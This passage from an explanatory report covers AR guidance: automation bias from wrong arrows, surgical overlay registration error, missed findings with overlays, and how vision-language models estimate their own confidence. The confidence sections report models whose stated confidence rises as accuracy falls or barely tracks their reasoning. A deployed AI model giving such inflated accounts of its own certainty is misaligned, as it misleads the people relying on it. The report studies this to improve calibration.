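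When both cues in a pair were wrong, people made slightly more errors than with a single wrong cue (0.15 standard deviations), but the difference was statistically significant only when Warden pooled the three experiments. The line to the target was the best single cue, but on the headset and in virtual reality, a wrong line did not cause significantly more errors than the weaker location cues did when they were wrong. So the lumberjack effect looks much weaker among cues that all give a location than it did between the arrow and the picture.

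In these experiments, both cues always pointed to the same wrong object, so the second gave no extra evidence that the first was right, even though a second cue can look like independent confirmation. Warden suggests that designers could use multiple cues to convey certainty, but that would work only if the cues could disagree, and an arrow and a highlight based on the same reading of one tag will always agree.

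The more promising pair is an arrow for finding the object and a picture for checking it. When the headset's cues were always correct, people made errors in 7.1% of searches with the small arrow alone and 3.0% when they also had a picture. Warden left pairs with pictures out of the analysis of wrong cues, so it is unclear whether the picture would keep people from being misled by a wrong arrow.

In all of these experiments, the researchers scripted the errors. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, instead examines AR cues from imperfect machine learning and also reports negative effects on search. (In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person or a script stands in for the machine.) Correct cues have continued to help. The group's laboratory, NUILab, reports that a guiding line saved 7.47 seconds when people searched all around them for several targets.

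### Does visible imperfection protect the user?

One experiment seems to show an advantage of unreliable cues. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, asked 16 military personnel to detect camouflaged targets in simulated terrain while doing a second task. Cues marked some of the targets and were either 100% or 75% reliable. The cues helped participants find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. But when an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, participants detected it more often if the cues were 75% reliable.

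This result is about attentional tunneling rather than automation bias, so it doesn't show that people stay alert when they can see that an assistant makes mistakes. Someone can look around more and still accept the wrong valve. In a 2001 article by the same two researchers, participants accepted wrongly cued targets 40% of the time, according to Warden. In that experiment too, imperfect cues reduced tunneling but made people worse at the cued targets.

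Sixteen people is a small sample, and Warden's experiments do not settle the question. In those experiments, an explosive device sometimes appeared, and no cue ever marked it. Participants missed it slightly more often when a cue marked their ordinary target, but the difference could easily be chance, even with all three experiments pooled. The pooled analysis also combined reliable and unreliable cues, so it could not show whether unreliability helped.

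Warning people that the cue could be wrong did little to make them check it. In the 2023 experiment, the warned group searched about as fast as the group with perfect cues, and still made errors in 87% of the searches where the arrow was wrong. In the dissertation's headset experiment, people took an average of 4.23 seconds with perfect cues and 4.39 seconds with imperfect cues on the searches where those cues were right. The extra 0.16 seconds is about half the time needed to inspect a single object in the search model.

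However, the students in the 2023 experiment had been told that the arrow was imperfect but got no feedback, so those who accepted a lookalike may never have known that the arrow was wrong. A technician who closes the wrong valve will usually find out, and might learn more from that mistake than from a warning.

Visible flaws in the graphics are no substitute for such experience. Bruder, Browne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual Factors Influencing Trust and Reliance with Augmented Reality Systems* that AR imagery often fails to match how people see the real world, which can make a system less believable. But users can't reliably tell from how shaky or crisp an arrow looks whether it is on the right valve.

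### A warning on a single arrow

Designers could make the arrows as accurate as possible and flag the doubtful ones, rather than make an assistant wrong a quarter of the time to keep its user alert. Warden recommends exploring ways to show a cue's reliability but did not test any. In these experiments, nothing about a cue indicated whether it was more doubtful than the others.

Suppose an assistant draws 100 arrows and 25 are wrong, as with the less reliable cues in the soldiers' experiment. It flags 30 arrows, including 20 of the wrong ones. Only five of the 70 unflagged arrows are wrong, so those are 93% reliable, while two-thirds of the flagged arrows are wrong. The flags show the technician which arrows are most worth checking, which a general warning cannot do. If people respond to a flag by comparing the valve with its tag, flags should reduce automation bias more than general unreliability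 does.

Flags on uncertain arrows may help less with unexpected events. Warden suggests that unreliable cues reduce tunneling because people trust them less and spread their attention more widely. If so, the benefit depends on the technician being a little wary of every arrow. Flags would give the technician good reason to trust the other 70 arrows more, and the tunneling that Yeh and Wickens found with perfect cues could return for those arrows. A leak next to valve 12 is just as dangerous when the assistant has read the tag correctly and so has not flagged the arrow.

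## What do errors in augmented reality surgery show?

The search experiments excluded registration error, in which an arrow misses the object it is meant for. Surgical researchers have measured this error to within about a millimetre by comparing an overlay with a patient or a plastic model of one. They have also tested whether surgeons who follow an accurate overlay notice other things in front of them. Most of the systems in these studies display a plan based on a scan, without an AI model interpreting the scene. The results therefore help show where an overlay lands and how it affects attention, but they provide little evidence about misread tags.

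### From scan to patient

Suppose a surgeon wants a headset to show the path a needle should take to a fluid-filled cavity in the brain. The surgeon marks the path on a 3D model of the head made from a CT scan, and the headset then has to lay the model over the real head. *SurgNavAR* (Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this on the HoloLens 2 and Magic Leap 2 headsets.

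The headset's camera first tracks printed patterns, one attached to the patient and one to each instrument, and software calculates each pattern's position and tilt from the image. To locate an instrument's tip relative to its pattern, the surgeon can rest the tip in a small hole and swivel the instrument while the software finds the one point that stays still. In the last step, called registration, the surgeon touches several landmarks on the patient with the tip, and the software calculates the rotation and shift that bring the same landmarks on the scan closest to them. Some systems match whole surfaces instead, by repeatedly pairing each measured point with the nearest point on the scan and moving the scan to shrink the gaps.

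Every step can add error. In Thabit and colleagues' calibration tests on the HoloLens 2, swivelling the instrument to locate its tip gave an average error of 1.2 mm with the best pattern and 4.9 mm with the worst. If the surgeon touches a landmark slightly off-centre, the registration also becomes less accurate.

Even a perfectly registered model can appear in the wrong place. A see-through display has to draw each graphic where the line from the wearer's eye to the target crosses the display, so the correct spot depends on where the eye is relative to the display. *Is Overlain Display a Right Choice for AR Navigation?*, a review of 60 papers, concludes that this position differs between users and may change during an operation.

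Users can also misjudge depth. Fischer, Potts and colleagues (2025), in *AR Surgical Navigation With Surface Tracing*, point to a conflict between two depth cues, because the eyes turn inward to suit a graphic's apparent distance but have to focus at the distance set by the display's optics. Current displays also handle occlusion poorly, so a target inside the skull can seem to float in front of it. In the paper's experiment, users placing simulated catheters in a model head were more accurate on every measure when the headset tracked the catheter and gave live feedback than when it only drew the planned path over the head.

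The patient's body also changes shape during surgery as the patient breathes, the skin stretches and the brain shifts. Thabit and colleagues' system can't correct for these changes, so a scan that matches the patient at the first incision may no longer match an hour later.

### How the errors combine

Target registration error is the distance between where the system places a target and where the target is, measured at points not used for alignment. Fiducial registration error is the misfit that remains at the landmarks used for alignment. A system can calculate fiducial registration error during an operation without further measurement, so it is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

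Thabit and colleagues' results show why that is risky. When they registered a model head on the HoloLens 2 with ten landmarks, the fiducial error was 2.2 mm and the target error was 2.1 mm. With one set of six, the fiducial error fell to 1.4 mm but the target error rose to 2.8 mm. Their target error here covers all ten landmarks, including those used for the fit. Fewer landmarks are easier to fit closely, but a close fit at those points doesn't guarantee a close fit elsewhere.

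To predict the target error, engineers follow each small error through the chain. Let r be the line from the tracked pattern on the patient to the target. If the registration is off by a small shift δt and a small rotation δθ, in radians, the target moves by

e = δt + δθ × r.

The × is a cross product, which means that the rotation pushes the target sideways, and pushes it further the longer r is. A covariance matrix, Σ, describes how large such errors tend to be in each direction. It is a 3 × 3 table for errors in position. The diagonal holds the variance (the standard deviation squared) along each axis, and the other entries record whether errors along two axes tend to occur together. If the steps have independent errors,

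Σ(target) = J₁Σ₁J₁ᵀ + J₂Σ₂J₂ᵀ + …,

with one term for each step. Each J is a matrix that converts a small error in that step into a movement of the target. For a simple shift it changes nothing, and for a rotation it contains the components of r. Errors with a common cause need extra terms. For instance, one badly touched landmark can spoil both the shift and the rotation.

Along a single direction, the formula just adds variances. Take an invented system whose tracking and calibration errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm and whose registration shift has one of 1.5 mm. Together they come to

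√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.7 mm.

Now add a rotation error of 1 degree, with the target 100 mm from the pattern. One degree is about 0.0175 radians, so the target moves sideways by about 1.75 mm, and the total rises to

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 1.75²) ≈ 2.4 mm.

Eliminating both half-millimetre errors would reduce the 2.4 mm error only to 2.3 mm. Moving the pattern to 50 mm from the target would reduce it to 1.9 mm, and Thabit and colleagues advise placing the pattern as close to the target as possible. The 2.4 mm is a typical error rather than a limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 20 will exceed 4.7 mm in that direction.

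The same study allows a rough check of the arithmetic. Sixteen participants pushed a pointer along planned paths into a gelatin-filled model head. The average calibration error was 1.5 mm and the average registration error 2.4 mm. At the far end of the path, participants also strayed 1.4 mm from the line they saw. The square-root rule gives 3.2 mm, simple addition gives 5.3 mm, and the measured total was 3.0 mm. (These are average distances rather than standard deviations, so the agreement is only approximate.)

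At the entry point, participants were within 0.9 mm of the displayed path but 2.5 mm from the true one. They followed the overlay more precisely than its accuracy justified, and they could not have known this from their own performance.

### When the head turns

Delay behaves differently from these errors. If the head turns at 100 degrees per second and the image lags by 20 milliseconds, the overlay is out of place by

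100 × 0.02 = 2 degrees.

At half a metre, that is about 17 mm, seven times the total in the invented example. The shift has a predictable direction, grows with head speed and disappears when the head stops, so squaring it and adding it to the random errors would be misleading. Headsets can reduce it by predicting where the head will be when the image appears, though the prediction can fail when the wearer suddenly changes direction.

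This error will not appear if the wearer keeps still during a test. In the plant room, the technician is likely to see it while looking from one valve to the next, which is when the arrow is supposed to help most.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests have used models rather than patients, but in *Markerless Augmented Reality Registration for Surgical Guidance*, Yang, Necker and colleagues (2025) tested a HoloLens 2 during live operations to rebuild jaws with bone from the leg. Their system needs no printed pattern on the patient. The wearer moves a translucent red model roughly over the foot, ear or lower leg, and software then matches the scan to the skin measured by the headset's depth camera.

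In *Augmented Reality-Based Femur Registration With Head-Mounted Display and Infrared Tracking Device* (2026), Himpe, Neuville and colleagues aligned scans with plastic thigh bones as a step towards guiding hip replacements. *Mixed Reality Guidance of a Surgical Scalpel Using Magic Leap* (2025) reports a test on a 3D-printed liver.

| Source | Headset | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | HoloLens 2 | patients, seven trials | median 3.9 mm |
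| Himpe and colleagues | HoloLens 2 | six plastic thigh bones | mean 3.6 mm |
| Thabit and colleagues | HoloLens 2 and Magic Leap 2 | needle paths in a model head | mean 2.5 mm at entry, 3.0 mm at the far end |
| *Mixed Reality Guidance of a Surgical Scalpel Using Magic Leap* | Magic Leap | printed liver | mean 1.7 mm, maximum 3.1 mm |

Yang and colleagues give 5 mm as a common clinical limit for error, and all four averages are within it. Conventional navigation systems, which use external cameras and markers fixed to the patient, can keep errors below a millimetre.

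The figures are not directly comparable, and some probably understate the error. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from points on the overlay to the nearest point traced on the skin. This measure can miss much of the error if the overlay slides along a smooth shin, because every point on the overlay is still close to skin. Their median for the lower leg, 5.3 mm, is also hard to reconcile with their finding that 72% to 86% of the leg's surface lay within 5 mm of the overlay.

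Himpe and colleagues discarded 58 of their 592 measurements, almost a tenth, as outliers before calculating the average. That is defensible in a study of typical accuracy, since some outliers may have been slips of the stylus, but the largest errors matter most to a surgeon about to operate.

An error of 4 mm would be harmless in the plant room, where the handwheels are several centimetres apart. However, the pipes there have no pattern attached to them, and nobody touches landmarks with a calibrated pointer. The valve may also be two metres away, and at that distance a small error in angle can put the arrow on the next handwheel. The surgical figures are therefore best read as what a headset can do after careful preparation.

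### On the patient or beside the patient

An image shown beside the patient cannot be misaligned with them the way an overlaid image can. *Usability Study of Augmented Reality Visualization Modalities on Localization Accuracy* (Li, Luijten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surgeons lose much accuracy when the image is next to the head instead of over it. The 38 participants, 18 surgeons and 20 medical and dental students, wore a HoloLens 2 and drew hidden anatomy on foam heads. Each participant drew one side of the face with an overlaid image and the other with an adjacent 3D model, in random order.

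| | Overlaid | Adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| Error in placing points where nerves leave the skull | 14.4 mm | 15.8 mm |
| Error in the spacing between those points | 3.4 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Average error in drawing a nerve's path | 23.4 mm | 23.0 mm |
| Average error in drawing salivary glands | 37.1 mm | 34.1 mm |
| Time | 61 s | 77 s |
| Workload score | 39.8 | 40.8 |

The differences in points, spacing, glands and time were statistically significant. The errors were large mainly because participants had to draw on the surface while the structures lay beneath it. For the nerve points, each extra millimetre of tissue added 1.4 mm of error.

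The overlay's advantage in placing the points was also only 1.4 mm, less than the 5 mm that Li and colleagues had used in planning the trial as the smallest difference that would matter to a surgeon. Nineteen participants preferred the adjacent model, 18 preferred the overlay, and one was undecided. Some complained that the overlay hid the pen tip, and others complained that the adjacent model made them look back and forth.

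The overlay's clearest advantage was in spacing. When an overlay shifts as a whole, its parts stay the same distance apart, so a surgeon who has already exposed one landmark can measure from it. The same property could mislead someone in the plant room. If an assistant labels a row of valves and the overlay slips by one position, every label is wrong but the row still looks orderly.

An adjacent picture of the pipework would avoid that problem but would be somewhat slower to use. It would not protect the technician from a misread tag, just as the minimap did not protect people in Warden and colleagues' search experiment.

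### Can a surgeon see that the alignment has failed?

A registration sanity check is a quick test of whether the overlay still matches the patient. With a conventional system, the surgeon touches a recognisable landmark with a tracked probe and checks on a screen whether the probe appears in the same place on the scan. Condino, Cutolo and colleagues (2023), in *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions*, note that checking three landmarks that aren't in a line is enough to reveal a rotation. They add that surgeons should repeat the check during the operation, but usually do it once, at the start, on a single landmark.

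AR makes the check easier. The headset draws a model of something the surgeon can see, such as a tooth, and the surgeon looks at whether the drawing and the real tooth coincide. Condino and colleagues tested how well people can judge this. They took images from a headset used in jaw surgery and overlaid models of the patient's front teeth, the gum line around them or the orthodontic brackets attached to them. Then they deliberately shifted or rotated the models. Thirty-six engineers, physicists and doctors looked at 114 images and decided whether each alignment was acceptable. Errors of up to 0.5 mm counted as acceptable, and errors of 1 mm or 1.5 mm did not. (The rotations were large enough to move the edge of the model by the same amounts.)

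With the brackets, the median participant caught 79.2% of the bad alignments and correctly accepted 57.1% of the good ones. With solid models of the teeth, the figures were 60.4% and 64.3%. Condino and colleagues think the solid models hid more of the real teeth, which made people more likely to believe that the two matched. Shifts towards or away from the viewer were the hardest to see, and for one direction of rotation the median participant caught only half of the errors. Experience with AR made no significant difference.

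These rates are high enough to be useful but too low to rely on. Suppose that ten of every 100 checks involve a bad alignment. With the brackets, a surgeon would catch eight of the ten but also reject about 39 of the 90 good alignments. Once the surgeon accepted an alignment, the risk that it was bad would fall from 10% to about 4%, but five out of six rejections would be false alarms. Participants may have rejected "acceptable" images because they saw a real error, since 36 of the 42 contained one of half a millimetre.

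The participants judged still images, while a surgeon can move and look from the side, which should expose errors in depth. But the participants had nothing else to do. When Thabit and colleagues asked people to align a virtual head and torso by eye, the average error was 6.7 mm for the head and 8.3 mm for the torso, even though the participants had just seen the correct alignment and spent about seven minutes on each. When they touched landmarks instead, the average error was 2.8 mm for both, and the alignment took about half as long for the head and less than half as long for the torso.

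A similar check could help the technician tell a misread tag from a misplaced arrow. Along with the arrow, the assistant could draw a thin outline of the handwheel it means. An outline between two wheels would show a placement error. An outline that fitted wheel 13 exactly would suggest a misread tag, unless the overlay had slipped by exactly the distance between the wheels. Given how the solid teeth performed, the outline should follow an edge and leave the real wheel visible. Nobody in these studies tried this outside surgery. A system with a good estimate of its tracking error could also draw that estimate, as researchers have tried in surgical drilling, or remove the guidance when the error grows too large.

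### The complication that no one using AR noticed

The overlays discussed so far were in the wrong place. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) tested surgeons with an overlay that worked well. They asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target in a cadaver specimen. They randomly assigned 17 to see the ordinary video and 15 to see it with outlines of structures such as arteries and optic nerves drawn on it. No one wore a headset. The participants had no reason to expect two things close to the target: a loose screw, and an optic nerve draped into the sinus, which was a critical complication.

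| | With AR | Without AR |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed the screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed either | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 |
| Median distance from the target | 2.10 mm | 4.13 mm |

The overlay halved the distance from the target, but almost everyone using it missed both findings. The runway-obstacle experiment showed the same trade-off. The surgery study had a larger sample and its effect is unlikely to be chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The exact 95% confidence intervals for noticing the complication are 0% to 22% with AR and 18% to 67% without it. Ten of the 17 people without an overlay also missed the complication.

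The two groups also had different information, since only the AR group saw where the hidden structures were. The overlay may have been harmful because it lay over the scene, or because any guidance gives people something to follow. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), includes two later experiments that help to separate these explanations.

In the first study, from 2014, Dixon's group gave 50 participants the same navigation information, either overlaid on the endoscope's picture or on a second monitor. Eight of the 25 participants with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second monitor. Only one participant, who had the overlay, noticed the complication. The overlay no longer improved accuracy.

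Marcus and colleagues (2015) had 50 medical students and junior doctors search for an aneurysm in a model head that also contained a surgical clip. Nine of the ten participants without guidance noticed the clip, compared with four of the ten who had guidance on a separate screen and ten of the 30 who had one of three kinds of overlay. The groups were too small for the difference between the separate screen and the overlays to mean much, but participants with either form of guidance noticed the clip far less often than those without it. Guidance itself seems to account for much of the drop in detection, and laying it over the scene may add to the drop.

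### An experiment in which the overlay did no harm

Another experiment, published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2015, found no such effect. Seventy-three surgeons and residents watched a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, and the others just watched. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre.

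According to Hults and colleagues, 29% of participants noticed the swab without an overlay, 29% with the wireframe and 20% with the solid overlay. Counting made a much larger difference than the overlay did. Of those who counted, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who only watched. About nine in ten noticed the suture, whether they counted or only watched.

The original researchers suggest that AR did harm in the earlier experiments because it gave people more to do, such as keeping a tracked probe in the camera's view. That would fit the military pilots who flew worse while aiming their heads. But the video viewers didn't need the overlay to count instruments or simply watch, while Dixon's participants were using the outlines to find their way. The video experiment is therefore weak evidence about overlays that people have to follow. Its groups were also small enough to hide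 a substantial effect, since seven out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from 13% to 51%.

The workload result is probably more useful for an overlaid assistant. A technician counting turns of a handwheel is likely to miss more than a technician who is standing back and looking, whether or not the display shows an arrow.

### Is it inattentional blindness?

Hults and colleagues set three conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without detecting it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking people or recording an action that clearly shows they noticed. They reviewed 14 papers on medicine, four of them on AR surgery, and found that most did not clearly meet the conditions.

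Three of the four AR papers used two unexpected objects. Someone who spots the screw may start looking for other oddities, and so deliberately divide their attention from then on. The papers do not report which object each person noticed first. Dixon and colleagues also asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had seen a screw, but did not specify which answer counted as noticing. Marcus and colleagues used only one object but did not explain how they measured noticing.

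The first objection only slightly weakens Dixon and colleagues' main comparison. Of the 17 people without AR, seven noticed the screw, seven noticed the complication and 12 noticed at least one, so only two noticed both. Even if the screw alerted those two to the complication, excluding their detections would still leave five of 17 without AR against none of 15 with it. The uncertainty about the questions is harder to dismiss, because only four of the 32 participants reported anything unusual when asked in general terms.

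Hults and colleagues conclude that medical staff clearly do miss important things in plain view during demanding tasks, and that surgeons with AR navigate better but are less likely to notice other problems. They are less sure that inattentional blindness is the cause. They acknowledge that the cause doesn't matter to the patient, but it affects the remedy. People who do well on attention tests also tend to do better when they have to divide their attention, so selection and training might reduce misses caused by divided attention. But these tests barely predict who will notice something truly unexpected. For those cases, they suggest an additional review by people with different expectations or goals.

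A sanity check would not have revealed the screw in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. The check directs the surgeon's attention to a real landmark that the surgeon already expects to see, and the overlay would presumably have passed. In the plant room, a colleague who watches the pipes for leaks without an arrow to follow may be a better safeguard than a more accurate arrow.

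## How can the assistant know that it is unsure?

Engineers can estimate how far off a surgical overlay is likely to be by measuring the error in each step that places it. They have no similar errors to measure when a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text) reads a half-painted tag as 12, so any estimate of whether the reading is right has to come from the model's internal workings or from its record on similar tags. If that estimate is poor, the overlay will flag the wrong arrows, however well designed the flag is.

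### Calibrated but unhelpful

To check whether confidence is calibrated, engineers collect answers they can mark, group them by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its results. Here are 100 invented readings of valve tags:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
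| 95% | 50 | 44 | 88% | 7 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. In this case it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5 percentage points, and the assistant is overconfident in every group. The groups need to be large, though. With only 20 answers, chance alone typically moves the share right by about 11 points, so the gap of 5 in the top row means nothing.

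A useful confidence estimate needs a low ECE, and it must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This assistant was right 76 times out of 100. If it attached "76%" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the technician would have no idea which tags to check. The worst errors also may not show up in ECE, because it is an average. Six of the 24 wrong answers in the table had a confidence of 95%, and the technician is least likely to check those.

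### Probabilities from inside the model, and confidence on request

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) score each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and converting the average back into a probability. This adds almost no delay or power use, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. However, a company that rents a closed model in the cloud may not have access to them.

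Token probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. If "close" and "shut" are equally good verbs, each gets a lower probability, even when there is no doubt about the valve. In a longer answer, averaging can instead make the score too high. If the three words of "Close valve 12" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6, averaging them in the same way gives 0.84, which hides the doubt about the number, the only word that can send the technician to the wrong valve. Designers should therefore score the valve number separately. Even that score can stay high when a fogged lens or an unfamiliar typeface makes the model misread the tag, because probabilities don't necessarily drop on images unlike the training data.

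The assistant can also ask the model for a percentage. This works with closed models and costs only a few more tokens, or a longer wait if the model reasons about its confidence first. But the percentage is just more generated text, and it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* examines this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses a prompt that makes the model write down what it sees, then its reasoning, then a confidence score from 0 to 10 for each. When the researchers varied those written steps, the distribution of scores for vision hardly changed in roughly 64% to 73% of comparisons. ("Hardly" here means a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, where 0 means identical distributions.)

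*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to give separate confidence scores for vision and reasoning, because a single score cannot distinguish a misread image from a bad inference. There are no labels for what a model perceived, so the method estimates visual certainty from how much the output changes when the image is distorted and from how concentrated the token probabilities are. The training improved calibration across thirteen benchmarks. But in the *Mirage* experiments, it also raised the share of vision scores that hardly changed, to between 70% and 79%.

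Both results can be true. A model could learn how often it gets a type of question right and always give that figure as its confidence. It would be well calibrated on average, but the figure would not depend on the paint on this particular tag, and it would be too high in a plant with dirtier tags.

Doubt expressed in words is no easier to interpret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. An AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates, but the three companies ranked in the same order. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so some models may hedge more often whether or not they are right.

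### Asking several times

An assistant can put the same question to the model five times and compare the meanings of the answers. Four answers of 12 and one of 13 suggest more doubt than five answers of 12. This takes about five times as much computing as asking once. Cloud servers can run the five attempts at once, so the user waits only for the slowest, but a chip in the glasses would probably have to run them one after another. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant*, a survey of assistants that guide people through tasks, that detecting a mistake five seconds after it happens is of little use. Five one-second attempts in a row would take that long.

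Repeating a question also misses errors that the model makes every time. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and also wrote it in four versions to test whether models were consistently right. On average, questions that a model failed on all six runs accounted for about half of the shortfall in consistency.

The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and at least one of four tries was right 97.9% of the time, so asking again almost never produced a right answer that the first try had missed. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, was right 74.8% of the time on a single try, and at least one of four tries was right 85.4% of the time. Asking more than once may therefore be more useful for weaker models, including those small enough to run on the glasses.

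Kelly and colleagues do not report whether a model gave the same wrong answer each time. If its answers varied, the disagreement would still be a sign of uncertainty. But if glare hides the stroke that distinguishes a 2 from a 3, all five attempts start from the same misleading image. Taking a picture from another angle would probably reveal more than trying again with the same image.

### A trained checker

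Engineers can train a second, smaller model, or checker, to predict whether the assistant's answer is right. With many past answers marked right or wrong, the checker can learn that errors are more likely when the image is blurred, the light is poor or a tag is at a steep angle. Because it is small, the checker could probably run on the glasses in a fraction of a second. If it uses only the image, it can run before the answer comes back from the cloud.

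The checker's main weakness is that it depends on the errors in its training data. If all of its examples came from dry, well-lit rooms, it may not react to steam on the lens. When the cloud provider replaces the main model, the errors change, and the checker may immediately be out of date.

False alarms are also hard to avoid in a related task, detecting a wearer's mistakes from first-person video. In the survey by Li and colleagues, one detector that uses gaze caught 59% of the mistakes in HoloAssist, a large set of recordings, but only 14% of its alarms were correct. When most steps are correct, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. A system that checks the answers of a usually correct assistant has the same problem.

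### A set of candidates instead of a score

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidates that contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance. Suppose engineers want 90% coverage. They collect 99 tags whose numbers they know, record the probability the model gave to the correct number on each, and rank them from highest to lowest probability. If the 90th probability is 0.20, the set for any new tag contains every number with a probability of at least 0.20.

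For a clean tag, the model might give 12 a probability of 0.97, so the set contains only 12. For the half-painted tag, it might give 0.62 to 12, 0.31 to 13 and 0.07 to 18, so the set contains 12 and 13.

This works because a new tag from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90. In symbols,

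P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

with α = 0.1 here. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. The slow work happens in advance, and the glasses only have to compare a few numbers with a threshold. If a closed model hides its probabilities, engineers can use the share of repeated answers instead, at the cost of running the model several times.

The coverage is an average over all tags. Suppose 80 of every 100 tags are clean and 20 are partly covered with paint. The set could contain the right number for 96% of the clean tags and only 66% of the painted ones, and coverage would still be 90%. If a later paint job raises the number of painted tags to 60 of every 100, coverage falls to 78%. The software will still report 90% until someone checks a new batch of tags. Larger sets might be a warning sign, but the sets stay small when the model assigns a high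 probability to a wrong number.

### Why one score misleads

A set of tag numbers only covers the doubt about recognition. Suppose that recognition is right with probability 0.95, the placement of the arrow with probability 0.9 and the advice with probability 0.9, and that the three fail independently. The probability that all three are right is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77.

If the display shows only the recognition score, the technician sees "95%" beside an arrow that is right 77% of the time. The probability that the arrow is placed correctly would have to come from a different calculation, such as the position covariance that surgical engineers use, so designers would need to calibrate it separately.

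The errors may not be independent, since a sudden head movement can both blur the tag and disrupt the tracking. With the same three probabilities, the arrow would be right 90% of the time if the errors overlapped as much as possible and 75% of the time if they never overlapped. Engineers can find out where a system falls in that range only by measuring how often the final arrow is right.

Placement and advice contribute more to the errors than recognition does. In the independent case, placement and advice are each wrong for about 43% of the bad arrows, and recognition is wrong for about 22%. (These add up to more than 100% because some arrows are wrong in more than one way.) Cleaning the tag and confirming that it reads 12 would raise the probability that the arrow is right from 77% to only 81%, while confirming the arrow's position would raise it to about 86%. If the assistant keeps the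 three estimates separate, it can suggest the check that would help most.

### Thirty frames of the same paint

Extra video frames add little evidence about what a tag reads if the same paint covers the same part of it in every frame. Software that treats each frame as new evidence will therefore become overconfident. Suppose that 12 and 13 are equally likely at first, and that a frame showing this pattern of paint and metal is four times as likely if the tag reads 12. One frame then raises the probability of 12 to 80%. If the software multiplies the odds by four for every frame, then after five frames, a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and its confidence is 99.9%.

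A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the extra frames are worth. If the errors in any two of n measurements have a correlation of ρ, the average of all n is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1. More video of the same kind adds practically nothing, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ. A view from the other side or a wiped tag is worth more, because it removes the shared cause of error. The assistant should count views that differ in some useful way, and it can ignore most of the frames between them.

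The assistant's confidence should also fall as its information gets older. Suppose it is 99% sure that nobody has rerouted the flow through line 12, and there is a 1% chance each minute that someone will. After an hour without new information, its confidence should be 0.99 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 54%. Confidence should fall at a different rate for each estimate, because the number on the tag rarely changes, while the arrow's position can be out of date as soon as the user turns their head.

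In *EgoSAT*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' confidence responds to this kind of uncertainty. They wrote about 4,800 questions on first-person videos and showed the models only the footage before each question. They measured confidence as the highest token probability among four answer letters. One task was to predict what the wearer would do next. The researchers labelled a question unpredictable if the scene was about to change abruptly or if very different actions often follow the current one.

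| Model | Predictable: right | Predictable: confidence | Unpredictable: right | Unpredictable: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.6% | 68.4% | 28.1% | 73.0% |
| TimeChat-Online-7B | 33.5% | 49.6% | 29.0% | 48.8% |
| TimeChat-Online-7B after extra training | 57.2% | 52.2% | 47.0% | 48.8% |

On the unpredictable questions, Qwen's accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, but its confidence rose. Lei and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to distinguish predictable situations from uncertain ones.

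The last row is more encouraging than that conclusion. After extra training on this task, TimeChat's confidence was within about five points of its accuracy on both kinds of question. On predictable questions, its confidence averaged 58.5% when it was right and 43.6% when it was wrong, compared with 51.5% and 48.7% before. However, the training used the same kind of video and question as the test, so the improvement might not carry over to a plant room.

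Lei and colleagues also asked models about increasingly distant future and past events. Of eight models, only Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed a clear fall in confidence with distance in both directions. In another task, models had to detect when the wearer started or stopped handling an object. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 17% of cases for starting and 21% for stopping, compared with 64% and 61% for people. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the confidence figures cover only open models, so the best current models may do better.

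### Guessing and seeing in late 2026

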